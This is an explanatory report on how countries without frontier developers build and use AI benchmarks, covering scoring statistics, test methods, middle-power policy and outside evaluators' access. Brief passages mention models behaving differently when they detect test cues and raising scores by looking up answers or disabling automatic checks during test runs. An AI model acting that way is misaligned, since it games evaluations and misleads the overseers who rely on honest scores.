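# National AI benchmarks and evaluation capacity in countries that do not build frontier models

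## Benchmarks, evaluations and countries without frontier developers

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A national benchmark is one built around a single country's language, law, institutions or risks, or adopted by a government for its own decisions. Much of the interest in national benchmarks comes from countries that use advanced AI but don't build it. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Other countries buy access to these models, or download the ones whose developers allow it, and have to judge them without having seen how they were trained.

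### From a test item to a score

Suppose that a consumer agency, in an invented country where the law gives buyers a two-year guarantee, wants to know whether chatbots advise its citizens correctly. One item in its test might run:

> A kettle stops working fourteen months after purchase. What does national law require of the seller? (A) Nothing. (B) A free repair or replacement. (C) A refund of half the price. (D) A repair at the buyer's expense.

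A program sends the question to the model, reads the letter it gives and compares it with the answer key. The model gets one point for B and none for anything else. If the test has 200 such items and a model gets 164 right, it scores 82 per cent. Blind guessing would score about 25 per cent, so only scores above that level suggest ability. If the 200 questions resemble a random draw from all those the agency might have asked, the standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 200), or about 2.7 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval then runs from roughly 77 to 87 per cent, so a rival model that scores 79 per cent is not clearly worse.

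Real legal advice is seldom a choice among four options. If the agency lets the model write its own answers instead, someone has to grade them using a rubric, a written scheme with explicit criteria for each mark. Human grading is slow, so evaluators often give the rubric to a second language model, known as an LLM judge. The agency then has to check whether the judge grades as a lawyer would.

In its broad sense, "evaluation" means any empirical assessment of an AI system, including running a benchmark, but usage is not settled. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks. It notes that others call this a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for testing as a whole. The broad sense is more convenient here because much testing involves no fixed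 set of questions.

### Attacks, trials and monitoring

A benchmark puts the same questions to every model without involving users. Other methods are somewhat less uniform but provide other information. A pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) illustrates the differences well. It tested several small chatbots in three ways on the same everyday tasks, including planning a meal.

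In what NIST calls model testing, a form of benchmarking, the chatbot received a fixed list of prompts, such as a request for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs for a coeliac patient. In red-teaming, human testers tried, as instructed, to make the chatbot produce recipes with allergens or other forbidden ingredients, or withhold food information it should have given. In field testing, people used the chatbot to plan meals around their own diets, chatted for as long as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire, which included a question on how likely they were to cook the result.

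The three methods gave different results. NIST turned the annotators' labels and the testers' answers into risk scores with a maximum of 10, where higher is worse. One meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts, 3.39 under attack and 2.80 in the field test with people. A travel planner scored 0.72, 2.88 and 2.36 on the same tests. Compared with the field test, the fixed prompts overstated the meal planner's risk and understated the travel planner's. These are example outputs from a pilot with eight prompts for meals and five for travel, so the decimals are not reliable. Even so, the differences between methods matter when a government proposes to rely on a single kind of test.

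Human uplift studies are user trials that measure how much better people perform a task with a model than with what they had before, such as an internet search. Monitoring starts once the model is in general use and draws on logs, complaints and incident reports. For example, a government might count the citizens who lost a claim after following a chatbot's advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports monitoring because testing before release cannot anticipate every way in which a model will fail, as its uses are too many and too varied. However, monitoring finds a harm only after somebody has suffered it, and only if somebody records it.

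### Capability and safety

The kettle question tests capability, meaning what a model can do. A safety test examines what harm a model may do and which requests it refuses. A safety item for the same agency might have a user ask for a forged receipt to make an expired guarantee look valid, and the model passes by declining. A model that declined every request would also pass but would be useless, so a sensible safety test includes harmless requests that look a little like harmful ones. NIST's pilot counted a violation whenever the chatbot wrongly released or wrongly withheld information. Evaluators also distinguish a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave, from its capabilities.

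One assessment can produce findings about both capability and safety. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone with the hardware can download its trained parameters and run it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that it scored 32 per cent on a capability benchmark of 41 recent flaws in V8, a piece of browser software. It did not manage to run code of its own choosing, the most severe outcome, on any of the 41, while the most capable closed models did so on about twenty. On safety, AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. They tested the closed models with some safeguards switched off to measure maximum capability, so the comparison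 does not describe what an ordinary customer of those models would get.

Skill at finding flaws in a browser helps both those who defend a hospital network and those who attack it, so a high capability score is not good or bad news in itself.

Security is also distinct from safety. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) follows NIST's vocabulary, in which a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment, while a secure one keeps intruders away from the model and its data. Governments often blur these distinctions. The paper identifies 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in the laws, guidance, strategies and bills it covers, and the great majority name a type of test without giving a benchmark, a threshold or a condition for failure.

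### AI middle powers

The same study defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate a model where it is created, but whose market, regional influence or regulation affects how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. Earlier writing on AI used the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues dropped the economic criterion because it would exclude places whose rules matter for other reasons. Kenya and Nigeria, for example, are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers in the sample. The twenty jurisdictions in the study are the European Union, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, India, Singapore, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Australia.

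They use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, to decide which jurisdictions host a frontier developer. A jurisdiction hosts one if a company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026, according to published third-party estimates. They take this threshold from a Californian statute. France and Canada are the boundary cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but the estimates put both companies below the threshold, so both countries count as middle powers.

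Outsiders can apply the test, but it measures compute, which is only a proxy for capability. A well-made model can outperform a larger one, and a single large training run in France would be enough to reclassify the country. A country below the threshold can also still have an AI industry. Woodward and Rogoyski use blunter terms, calling the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries "dependent states" "to varying degrees". Their example of dependence is from June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

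Britain is hard to classify because its main frontier developer, Google DeepMind, is based in London but American-owned. Balayev (2026), in *Why Conservatives should take AI seriously*, lists DeepMind's London headquarters among the country's strengths. Just Security recalls Google's purchase of the company in 2014 as a warning about what becomes of British technology companies. The UK is a middle power, and belongs among the twenty where Schwab and colleagues put it, only if ownership matters more than where the laboratory is located. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms* (2024) presents DeepMind as a symbol of both British ability and Britain's failure to compete at the frontier without American patronage.

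The term "middle power" is no more settled in British usage. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) treats the UK as a middle power and notes that the frontier models and most of the compute are in the United States. In a speech reported in The National's *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London* (2026), the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, spoke of collaborating with "so-called middle powers", which leaves unclear whether she counted the UK among them. The classification matters in practice because few other national bodies can work as closely with the leading developers as AISI does, so its record may be a poor guide to what Chile or Kenya could obtain by asking.

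### The International Network

Government testing bodies have their own forum, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) names CAISI, the American body, as its founder. It changed its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change on 9 December, along with Britain's new role as coordinator. The new name dropped "Safety", and the members described their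 shared purpose as the science of measurement. The Network had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026, as AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records, and by then it had completed its first guidance on running tests. Its members also carry out joint testing exercises. All of them except the United States are on Schwab and colleagues' list of middle powers.

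### How a score can mislead

Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. If the consumer agency posts its 200 questions and answers online and a developer's web crawler collects them, the developer's next model may score 95 per cent from memory and still give a citizen wrong advice about a broken kettle when the circumstances differ slightly from those in the test. Keeping some items private, as a held-out set, lowers the risk.

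A test is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. If five models score between 97 and 99 per cent on the agency's test, at most four questions separate the best from the worst, and a few mistakes in the answer key could account for that gap. The test can still show that a model meets a minimum standard, which may be all a ministry needs.

Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A test of "national legal reasoning" translated from American bar exam questions would mostly measure knowledge of American law, and the quality of the translation would also affect the scores.

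External validity is whether a test result holds in real use. The model that scored 82 per cent on clearly written questions may do worse with a worried person who writes in dialect and leaves out details such as the date of purchase. Models may also behave differently when cues in the input suggest a test, and the International Network's guidance warns that a model can detect such cues without mentioning them in its output.

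Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is made a target. Suppose the ministry announces that it will buy only models that score above 90 per cent on the agency's test. Developers then have an incentive to train their models on four-option guarantee questions, which raises the score without improving the advice. Contamination, by contrast, can happen without any such incentive. Similarly, during a single test run, a model may raise its score by searching for the answers online or by disabling the automatic checks that its program has failed.

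A government considering building or adopting a national benchmark faces three questions. What purpose would the benchmark serve, given that so many public tests already exist? How can a country test a model that it did not build and whose developer has no obligations to it? And what does a score predict about the model's performance once people depend on it?

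## The arguments for and against a national benchmark

Many public AI tests already exist, so a government needs a reason to pay for another. It can use a national benchmark to inform public buyers, set a condition for market access, help choose which domestic models to fund, warn of risks particular to the country, or push foreign developers to improve the abilities it cares about. These purposes impose different and partly incompatible requirements on the test.

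### What each purpose requires

India's testing of AI for buyers is most advanced in health care. Officials want AI to help process the nearly 40,000 claims a day that the country's public health insurance scheme handles across more than 1,900 treatment packages. Sunil Kumar Barnwal, who heads the National Health Authority, argues that systems trained on foreign data may work badly in India because diseases, demographics and medical practice differ. Rediff's *How India Is Leading The Way In Health AI Benchmarking* (2026) reports that he expects a national benchmarking platform to help policymakers, hospitals and citizens judge whether a tool suits Indian conditions. Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) describes a platform launched in August 2026, Voice of India, that has a similar aim for speech, documents, language models and legal reasoning.

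A buyer's test has to resemble the work and cover the products on offer, but it doesn't have to be hard. If four products all read claim forms well enough, the buyer can choose on price.

A single score matters far more when market access depends on it. A company that fails will contest the result, so the regulator must be able to defend the answer key, the pass mark and the margin of error. Suppose a test has 3,000 questions and a pass mark of 85 per cent, and a model would answer 84 per cent of all such questions correctly. The standard error of its score is about 0.67 percentage points, so it has roughly a 7 per cent chance of passing by luck. With five attempts on fresh questions, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 30 per cent. The regulator therefore has to limit attempts, keep the questions secret and establish exactly which version of the model it tested.

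A ministry that funds domestic models has to distinguish between competing models of similar strength, most of them well below the frontier. The benchmark score need not decide which model it funds. South Korea ran a contest among domestic models and eliminated the top scorer. Published scores are a poor substitute for a common test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that Indian models do best on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and MATH-500, a mathematics test. The developers of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other frontier models no longer report scores on either, so a ministry that wants to know how far its own models trail would have to test the frontier models itself.

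Tests used to warn of national risks must measure the most a model can do, or the worst it will do. They must also remain difficult, because a warning is useful only before models reach the dangerous level. Local content matters too. *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks* (Deshmukh, 2026) cites Indian studies that found caste and religious stereotypes which Western fairness tests mostly miss. Deshmukh calls the remedy "evaluation sovereignty", the ability of a country's own institutions to design, audit and validate the tests they use to judge AI. Some results may have to stay confidential, since a public score for skill at attacking the national power grid would also interest attackers.

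A benchmark meant to steer developers needs publicity. Developers have to know what it rewards, current models have to score low enough to leave room for improvement, and the sponsor needs enough prestige for a good score to be worth announcing. A regulator using a benchmark to control which models enter its market has reason to disclose as little as possible. A country that wants both could compromise by publishing sample questions and keeping the scored ones private. But if the test is hard enough to interest frontier developers, every domestic model may score near zero, and the results won't help in choosing between them.

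### The steering argument

Steering promises the largest return on the money. Its proponents point out that a frontier training run costs billions of dollars, which no middle power will spend on one model, while the benchmarks that shaped the field cost a few million at most. Developers compete for prestige and want a score to announce on launch day. They take it from tests that researchers already respect, and leaving out a well-known test would look evasive. A country with a good enough test could therefore get the world's richest laboratories to use their own compute on its priorities.

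Scores have risen sharply on the AI benchmarks that serve as precedents, but none of these tests came from a government or controlled access to a market. MMLU, which students assembled in 2020 from exam material on the internet, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent on it, and frontier models now score above 90 per cent. On SWE-bench, where a model has to fix real faults in open-source software, scores rose from about 20 per cent in early 2024 to over 80 per cent in 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions released in January 2025, GPT-4o initially scored 2.7 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 37.5 per cent by February 2026.

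Proponents concede that a leaderboard alone would have little influence, so they add a rule on market access. In their hypothetical French example, the health authority would pay clinicians to write 3,000 questions on diagnosis, French treatment guidelines, drug names and medical law. It would keep the questions private, replace some every year and publish each frontier model's score. AI systems marketed for clinical decisions in France would have to reach a minimum score, which the authority would revise every two years. The national health insurer would refuse to pay for diagnosis with untested software, and hospitals would refer to the scores in their purchasing rules. Proponents expect that OpenAI and Anthropic, which want French hospitals as customers, would respond by training their next models to be better at French medicine.

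This test is estimated to cost USD 10-20 million to build, or USD 3,300-6,700 per question, and USD 2-3 million a year to maintain. Humanity's Last Exam had a prize pool of USD 500,000, or USD 200 per question, but IFP's *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025), a proposal from an American think tank, notes that the actual costs were far higher. It also puts the labour for TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, at 3,000 person-hours and nearly USD 1 million. IFP proposes that the US government budget USD 5 million per evaluation and another USD 5 million for the office that commissions them. These figures suggest that the French estimate is high but believable, and that the boldest version of the argument is wrong to put the cost of a national programme at under a million dollars.

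Proponents ask for USD 100 million over five years for a whole programme, which would include three major tests within 36 months and an institute with authority over procurement. Three tests at the French price would cost USD 30-60 million and two years of upkeep would add USD 12-18 million, leaving a reasonable sum for staff. Proponents describe the request as less than 5 per cent of what Canada and India are spending on compute. Canada's package is CAD 2.4 billion, or roughly USD 1.7 billion, and India's whole AI programme is about USD 1.25 billion. The request is small beside either programme, at about 6 per cent of Canada's and 8 per cent of India's, but it is below 5 per cent only when the two are added together.

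IFP's plan relies on public endorsement and a leaderboard rather than on restricting market access, and it counts uptake by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as a measure of success. If the United States adopted the plan, a Thai or Chilean test would have to compete for these developers' attention with tests endorsed by their home government.

### Whether developers have to take notice

Developers do report results on public tests, but they can choose from many. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed the coding results in 39 model releases by six developers over the year to October 2026 and counted 26 public benchmarks. Deshmukh reports that 63.2 per cent of the benchmarks highlighted in model releases appear in only one developer's releases. This casts doubt on the idea that leaving out a respected test looks evasive. MMLU has disappeared from recent releases for an innocent reason, which is that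 the best models now score close to the maximum on it, but *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment* points out that a developer may also drop a test for reasons of strategy, cost or positioning.

The same survey gives the steering argument some support. Of the 26 coding benchmarks, 24 fix the required behaviour in advance. None has public documentation describing tasks that require judging whether the requirement is sound, which software engineers also have to do. Developers seem to report results on the tests that exist, and an outsider who noticed a gap could fill it.

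A higher score may also overstate the improvement. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found models that could reproduce complete test questions with their reference answers, and *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that one model may beat another only because it has had more exposure to that type of task. Even a real gain in ability does not always help people get more work done. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) found that programmers who upgraded to higher-scoring models did not have more of their changes accepted, perhaps because they kept giving the new model tasks that the older one could already do.

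Proponents accept part of this, but reply that a national benchmark only has to lead to a better Thai medical model than would have existed without it, not an excellent one. That is a fair standard, but rising scores cannot show that a benchmark has met it, because they might have risen anyway.

### Hausa as a test case

Proponents draw their evidence on smaller languages from Hausa, which has some 54 million speakers, mostly in West Africa. *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety document for that model, shows in its results table that scores on a Hausa translation of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose from 26.1 per cent with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 75.4 per cent with GPT-4o. The card's text mistakenly gives the rise as 6.1 to 71.4 per cent, which are the table's scores for Amharic, a language of Ethiopia. The text later puts GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap between English and Hausa at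 roughly 54 points, which agrees with the table, since the model scored 80.3 per cent in English.

The questions are multiple-choice, and blind guessing yields about 25 per cent, so GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing in Hausa and far worse in Amharic, where it scored 6.1 per cent. In Amharic the model probably often failed to give an answer in a usable form, in which case part of the gain there came from answering properly. Rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, using (score − 25) / 75, GPT-4o's scores are about 67 per cent in Hausa and 62 per cent in Amharic, which are large improvements.

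It is much less clear that the test caused them. OpenAI worked with outside researchers on the translations to evaluate GPT-4o. *Uhura* (Bayes, Azime and colleagues, 2024) presented the resulting benchmark that December. OpenAI funded the work, and three of its employees co-wrote the paper. GPT-4o had been on sale since May, so its developers had no public Hausa ranking to compete on when they trained it.

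Other models also improved. Anthropic had no author on the paper, but its Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 73.8 per cent across six African languages, close to GPT-4o's 77.0. OpenAI's o1-preview, which differed from earlier models mainly by reasoning at length before answering, averaged 92.4.

General progress isn't the whole explanation, though. Bayes and colleagues found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o both scored 94.9 per cent on the English questions, but on the Hausa ones GPT-4 scored 24.6 per cent and GPT-4o scored 75.5 per cent. The English scores are so close to the maximum that they may hide some improvement, but a 51-point gain in Hausa must owe a good deal to better handling of the language. The cause could be more African text in the training data or a deliberate effort by OpenAI, which has not disclosed enough about its training for outsiders to tell. A fairer test of whether benchmarks steer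 developers would compare languages that have a prominent public test with similar languages that don't, over several generations of models.

The gap had still not closed by 2026, when the Masakhane African Languages Hub's *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI* warned of substantial drops in accuracy and named Hausa as one language in which a clinic might receive worse guidance than in English.

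The Hausa puzzle is an instance of a more general one. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied principal component analysis to benchmark scores. This method looks for weighted sums of the scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. One such sum accounted for about half the variation, and its weights were all positive, so models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Part of that correlation arises only because new models beat much older ones at nearly everything.

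Epoch AI offers two explanations. There may be a single underlying ability, so that a developer who raises it improves at everything. In that case, scores on a Thai medical test would rise whether or not Thailand had paid for the test. Or there may be many separate abilities, which developers raise together because customers want them all. Somebody would then have to pay for each improvement, and a government might influence which ones developers choose. Epoch AI finds some evidence for the second explanation in a weaker pattern that distinguishes Anthropic's models, which are strong at long computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The Hausa scores also fit the second explanation, since models with identical results in English differed so widely in Hausa.

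### Whether the market is large enough

A gate gives developers a commercial reason to care about the benchmark, and the strength of that reason depends on both the size of the market and how much special effort would improve a model's chance of passing. Let V be the profit a developer expects from the gated sales, p₀ the chance that its next model would pass without special effort, and p₁ the chance with it. The effort is then worth at most V × (p₁ − p₀). With an invented V of USD 50 million and p₁ of 0.95, a developer would spend up to USD 37.5 million if p₀ were 0.2, but only USD 7.5 million if it were 0.8. General progress raises p₀, so a gate has the least effect where models are improving fastest. If V were only USD 2 million, the effort would be worth at most USD 1.5 million even with p₀ at 0.2, and that may not buy much expert training material in the local language.

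The rule would also affect the frontier developer indirectly. In the French example, many applicants would be companies selling diagnostic software built on a foreign model. The only effect on the foreign developer would be lost sales to those companies, and doctors could still consult a general chatbot not marketed for clinical use. If no model passed, the country would deny its own hospitals the software.

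Requiring developers to pass a national benchmark before entering a market could also anger their home government. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that a market-entry rule that forces a company to change how it develops its models is in effect regulation of development, and that the United States will no longer tolerate much of it from abroad. He expects a developer that finds the EU's AI Act truly burdensome to enlist the US administration against it. In his view, such rules worked best when technical officials could settle them quietly, as with Europe's data protection law, and AI is now too prominent for that. Leicht is writing about regulation meant to make frontier AI safer for the world. A test of French medical knowledge is a more ordinary product standard and might provoke less anger, but proponents openly say they want to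 make such tests a condition of market entry because this would redirect American training budgets.

India is a good place to look for such a gate because it has a large health market and an official benchmark. The Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur and the National Health Authority developed the Benchmarking Open Data Platform for Health AI (BODH), which the government launched in February 2026 along with the *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (2026). The strategy recommends that compliance with standards on safety, bias and interoperability should determine whether AI applications may enter or remain in health systems. That is a market gate in principle, but the strategy is only guidance. The Press Information Bureau's *Trust, Diversity and Inclusion* (2026), a government briefing, calls the strategy "recommendatory" and presents BODH as a way to test products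 before wide use, with no pass mark.

No known Indian rule makes market access or reimbursement depend on a BODH score. The development website ICTworks says India's public health spending could have an enormous influence on vendors, but notes that procurement reform would require changes to treasury rules and that the strategy doesn't explain how to make them. It is less certain that no other country has such a rule. China, which requires security assessments of public chatbots, is the most likely to have one, though it has frontier developers of its own. Few of the testing provisions that Schwab and colleagues counted set any threshold. The market gate is supposed to give a benchmark its influence, but it remains largely untried in the countries it is meant for.

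### Saturation and safety tests

The benchmarks that proponents cite tend to become less useful over time. In 2026 OpenAI advised developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, because of contamination. Proponents reply to this, and to Goodhart's law, that saturation is the aim. They argue that models reached top scores on MMLU because developers had built what it measured, and that a sponsor should plan to replace each test after five to seven years. The first year of Humanity's Last Exam suggests that this lifespan may be optimistic and that a pass mark revised every two years could soon be too low to matter.

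Encouraging developers to raise their scores on a national benchmark is reasonable when it tests an ability the country wants more of, such as sound advice in Thai, as long as the ability improves along with the score. This argument fails for dangerous capabilities. Officials can use a test of whether a model can help a novice produce a pathogen to rule out that danger only while models do badly on it. If models came to do well, a sponsor who had made the test prestigious would have encouraged the dangerous skill.

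Refusal tests are harder to assess, because governments want models to pass them but a perfect score doesn't rule out rare failures. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent trials, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. A perfect score on 3,000 questions is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, or 40 failures a day in a service that receives 40,000 daily requests. Even that limit holds only if real requests resemble those in the test, and people who want to misuse a model will look for ones that don't. A saturated refusal test can still show that a model has become worse, but the sponsor needs new attacks to learn more about the models that pass.

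### Other uses of the money

Most countries with an AI budget spend it on computing and domestic models. India's programme set aside INR 20.46 crore of its INR 10,372 crore, about 0.2 per cent, for safe and trusted AI. Steering proponents regard most spending on computing and domestic models as wasted, because a national model will be worse than frontier models even in the national language. The Uhura results offer limited support for this view. AfroLlama, a version of Meta's Llama adapted to African languages, averaged 29.5 per cent across the six languages, well below Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. But AfroLlama is a small, cheap model, so its score is weak evidence of how well a billion-dollar national model would perform.

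With its own model and computers, an allied government could have kept essential services running, though less well, during the licensing cut-off of June 2026, which no benchmark could have made possible. Even proponents of the steering argument allow for some national computing for security purposes.

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that countries need frontier AI because firms, public services and defences that rely on weaker systems may lose to rivals with stronger ones, and that only the United States and China can build it. He therefore recommends that middle powers import it under long-term agreements between governments and developers, instead of depending on ordinary subscriptions. He distinguishes three risks. A supplier may raise prices, so countries should keep the ability to switch. It may ration capacity, so they should obtain computing from several providers and places.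 It may also cut a country off, so he recommends secure domestic computing for the most sensitive uses and a second-rank developer, such as France's Mistral, as a shared fallback for allies. He considers a full cut-off an extreme measure that would ruin the exporter's credibility. The June episode, brief or not, suggests that a licensing decision can block access in much the same way, with less deliberation.

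More broadly, Leicht advises middle powers, and the AI safety advocates who work in them, to put national interests before attempts to govern frontier development from outside. He wants them to defend against misuse, protect workers and tax revenue if income flows to American laboratories, and avoid conflicts that uneven access to AI could set off. A country strengthened this way might one day regain some influence over frontier development.

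This is an argument against using scarce diplomatic leverage to make a benchmark a condition of market access, but a much weaker one against a benchmark for the country's own use. A ministry negotiating an import agreement needs to know, before its first supplier raises the price, whether a second supplier's model could do the same work in the national language. A modest test designed for buyers could show this even if every foreign developer ignored it.

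## How an outside team tests a model it did not build

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its July 2026 guidance for outside teams, which it calls third-party evaluators. It expects many of them to be short of money and to use existing tests. The guidance deals mainly with automated capability tests, in which a program or an LLM judge grades the answers.

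The Network built on AI 800-2, a draft that NIST published in January 2026 and discusses in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST based the draft partly on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models with American organisations. Its three parts deal with choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network covers the first two in detail and does not cover how to interpret the results.

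### What the developer lets a team see

How much a team can learn depends on its access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by how deeply evaluators can examine a model and whether they can do so before its release.

Anyone with an account can test a model through its public interface, the chat page or programming interface that the company sells. This suits a buyer because it tests the product the buyer would get. The consumer agency with the kettle question could find out how often a chatbot gives correct advice, how often it refuses and what the service costs. It could not measure the model's full capabilities, because safeguards block some requests and usage limits may keep the sample small. Any danger it found would already be present in a product on sale. The company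 might also change the service between two runs. *compar:IA* (2026), which covers a French government site where people compare chatbots, reports that the site's team could not verify whether a closed model's answer came from the model alone or also from routing, extra processing or tools.

Testing through the public interface also puts a held-out set at risk, because every question passes through the provider's computers. The questions stay private only if the provider agrees not to keep them or train on them.

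A team avoids that problem when it can download the weights and run the model on its own machines. It can also keep a fixed copy and repeat the test a year later, read the model's internal states, and train the model further to see whether its safeguards survive. Charnock and colleagues consider this training especially valuable for open-weight models, since users can modify them in the same way. But the team can't tell from the weights what the developer trained the model on, so it is still hard to rule out contamination. A test of Kimi K3 is also weak evidence about the closed models that a country's citizens may prefer.

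With a pre-release interface, the team can question a model while the company still has time to change its launch plans. Companies mostly grant this access voluntarily. The developer may switch off some safeguards, provide a version it never trained to refuse, or show the model's written reasoning. The team can then tell whether the model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it. However, the team can try only a tiny part of what users might type, and questioning alone has proved unreliable for finding hidden backdoors and ways around safeguards.

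Outside teams often have little time as well. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, teams with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. A country that wants to test a model in its own language before release would therefore need to have its test ready before access begins.

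Access to model internals allows more precise measurement. Suppose a model gives 60 per cent of its probability to the correct letter in a multiple-choice question. A single attempt scores one or zero, so the team must repeat the question many times to estimate that probability. If the developer reveals the probabilities, the team can read the figure directly. (If the model reasons at length first, the figure holds only for that one line of reasoning, so repeats remain useful.) Evaluators with full access can also manipulate the model's internal states and uncover behaviour that questions miss, but they still cannot see how a customer would use the model's advice. Developers worry that such access would help outsiders copy the model. Charnock and colleagues think companies can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or inviting evaluators to their premises.

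### Stating the question and finding a test

The Network's first step is to write down why the team is testing. Suppose the consumer agency has to decide whether to put a chatbot on its website. The agency needs to define its construct, the specific ability it wants to measure, more precisely than "good at law". The construct might be the ability to give correct advice on the two-year guarantee to a person who writes in everyday language. The agency should also state what the construct leaves out, such as disputes over rent.

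The test should also measure each ability separately. If a model fails because it doesn't know the law, the agency could supply the text of the statute. If it fails because it misreads dialect, the agency needs a different model. The agency couldn't tell which remedy to choose from a single combined score. The purpose of the test also affects the scoring. Mean accuracy describes the typical case, while an agency worried about a single disastrous answer would look at the worst results. The Network considers it best practice to settle the methods and draft the report's format before the team gets the model, which makes it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards.

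Next, the team surveys existing benchmarks. Two free software packages, Inspect from AISI and Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, come with many public tests. The Network advises evaluators to read some of the questions and ask how each test relates to their purpose. They should check for saturation, contamination and limited variety. They should also look for a human baseline, because without one they cannot tell whether a score of 10 per cent is poor or remarkable. Earlier results from other evaluators help the team check that it has set up the test correctly.

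The Network also warns that automation can distort the choice of test. Four-option questions are easy to grade automatically, so an agency may end up testing whether a model can guess the right letter when it meant to test how well the model converses. The team should decide whether automatic grading suits its purpose, rather than use it just because the software offers it.

### Designing the protocol and getting the best from the model

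The protocol covers all the procedures for the test, including the questions, the wording of the prompts, the model's settings and the scoring. The agency must grade every model by the same rules, but the prompts can differ. If the agency intends to use one fixed prompt, it should test every candidate with that prompt. If it wants to know what each model can do, it may have to adapt the prompt to each one, since the wording of the instructions alone can cause a model to fail.

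Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as asking the model to divide a task into parts, giving it a command line, generating several answers and choosing the best, or having several copies of the model criticise each other. AISI cites research in which the gains were comparable to those from five to twenty times more training compute. A team that skips this step may conclude that a model is harmless when a skilled user could get it to do much more.

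For a buyer, elicitation means testing the model with the resources it will have in use. The consumer agency should give the model the statute and the search tool that its website would provide, and needn't test what twenty copies could achieve together.

The scoring rule can change the result as much as the prompt does. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt. If it gets five attempts and needs only one correct answer, it will score about 83 per cent. If it needs at least three correct answers out of five, it will score about 16 per cent. The first rule suits a programmer who can test each answer, and perhaps an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Neither rule suits a citizen who asks once and believes the reply. The Network therefore wants evaluators to report the number of attempts, how they combined them, and the reasoning effort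 setting, which controls how long a model works on an answer.

Elicitation can also inflate a score. If a team tries ten equally good prompts on the same 125 questions and reports the best result, luck alone could add up to six points, though less if all the prompts succeed on the same questions. The team can avoid this by choosing the prompt with one set of questions and calculating the final score with another.

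The Network suggests splitting the questions into three separate sets. The team uses an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions to see how the model behaves. It then tries out prompts and settings on a tuning set, which holds 70-80 per cent of the questions, and uses an evaluation set of 20-30 per cent only for the final score. Nobody should look at the evaluation set during tuning.

### How many questions a small test needs

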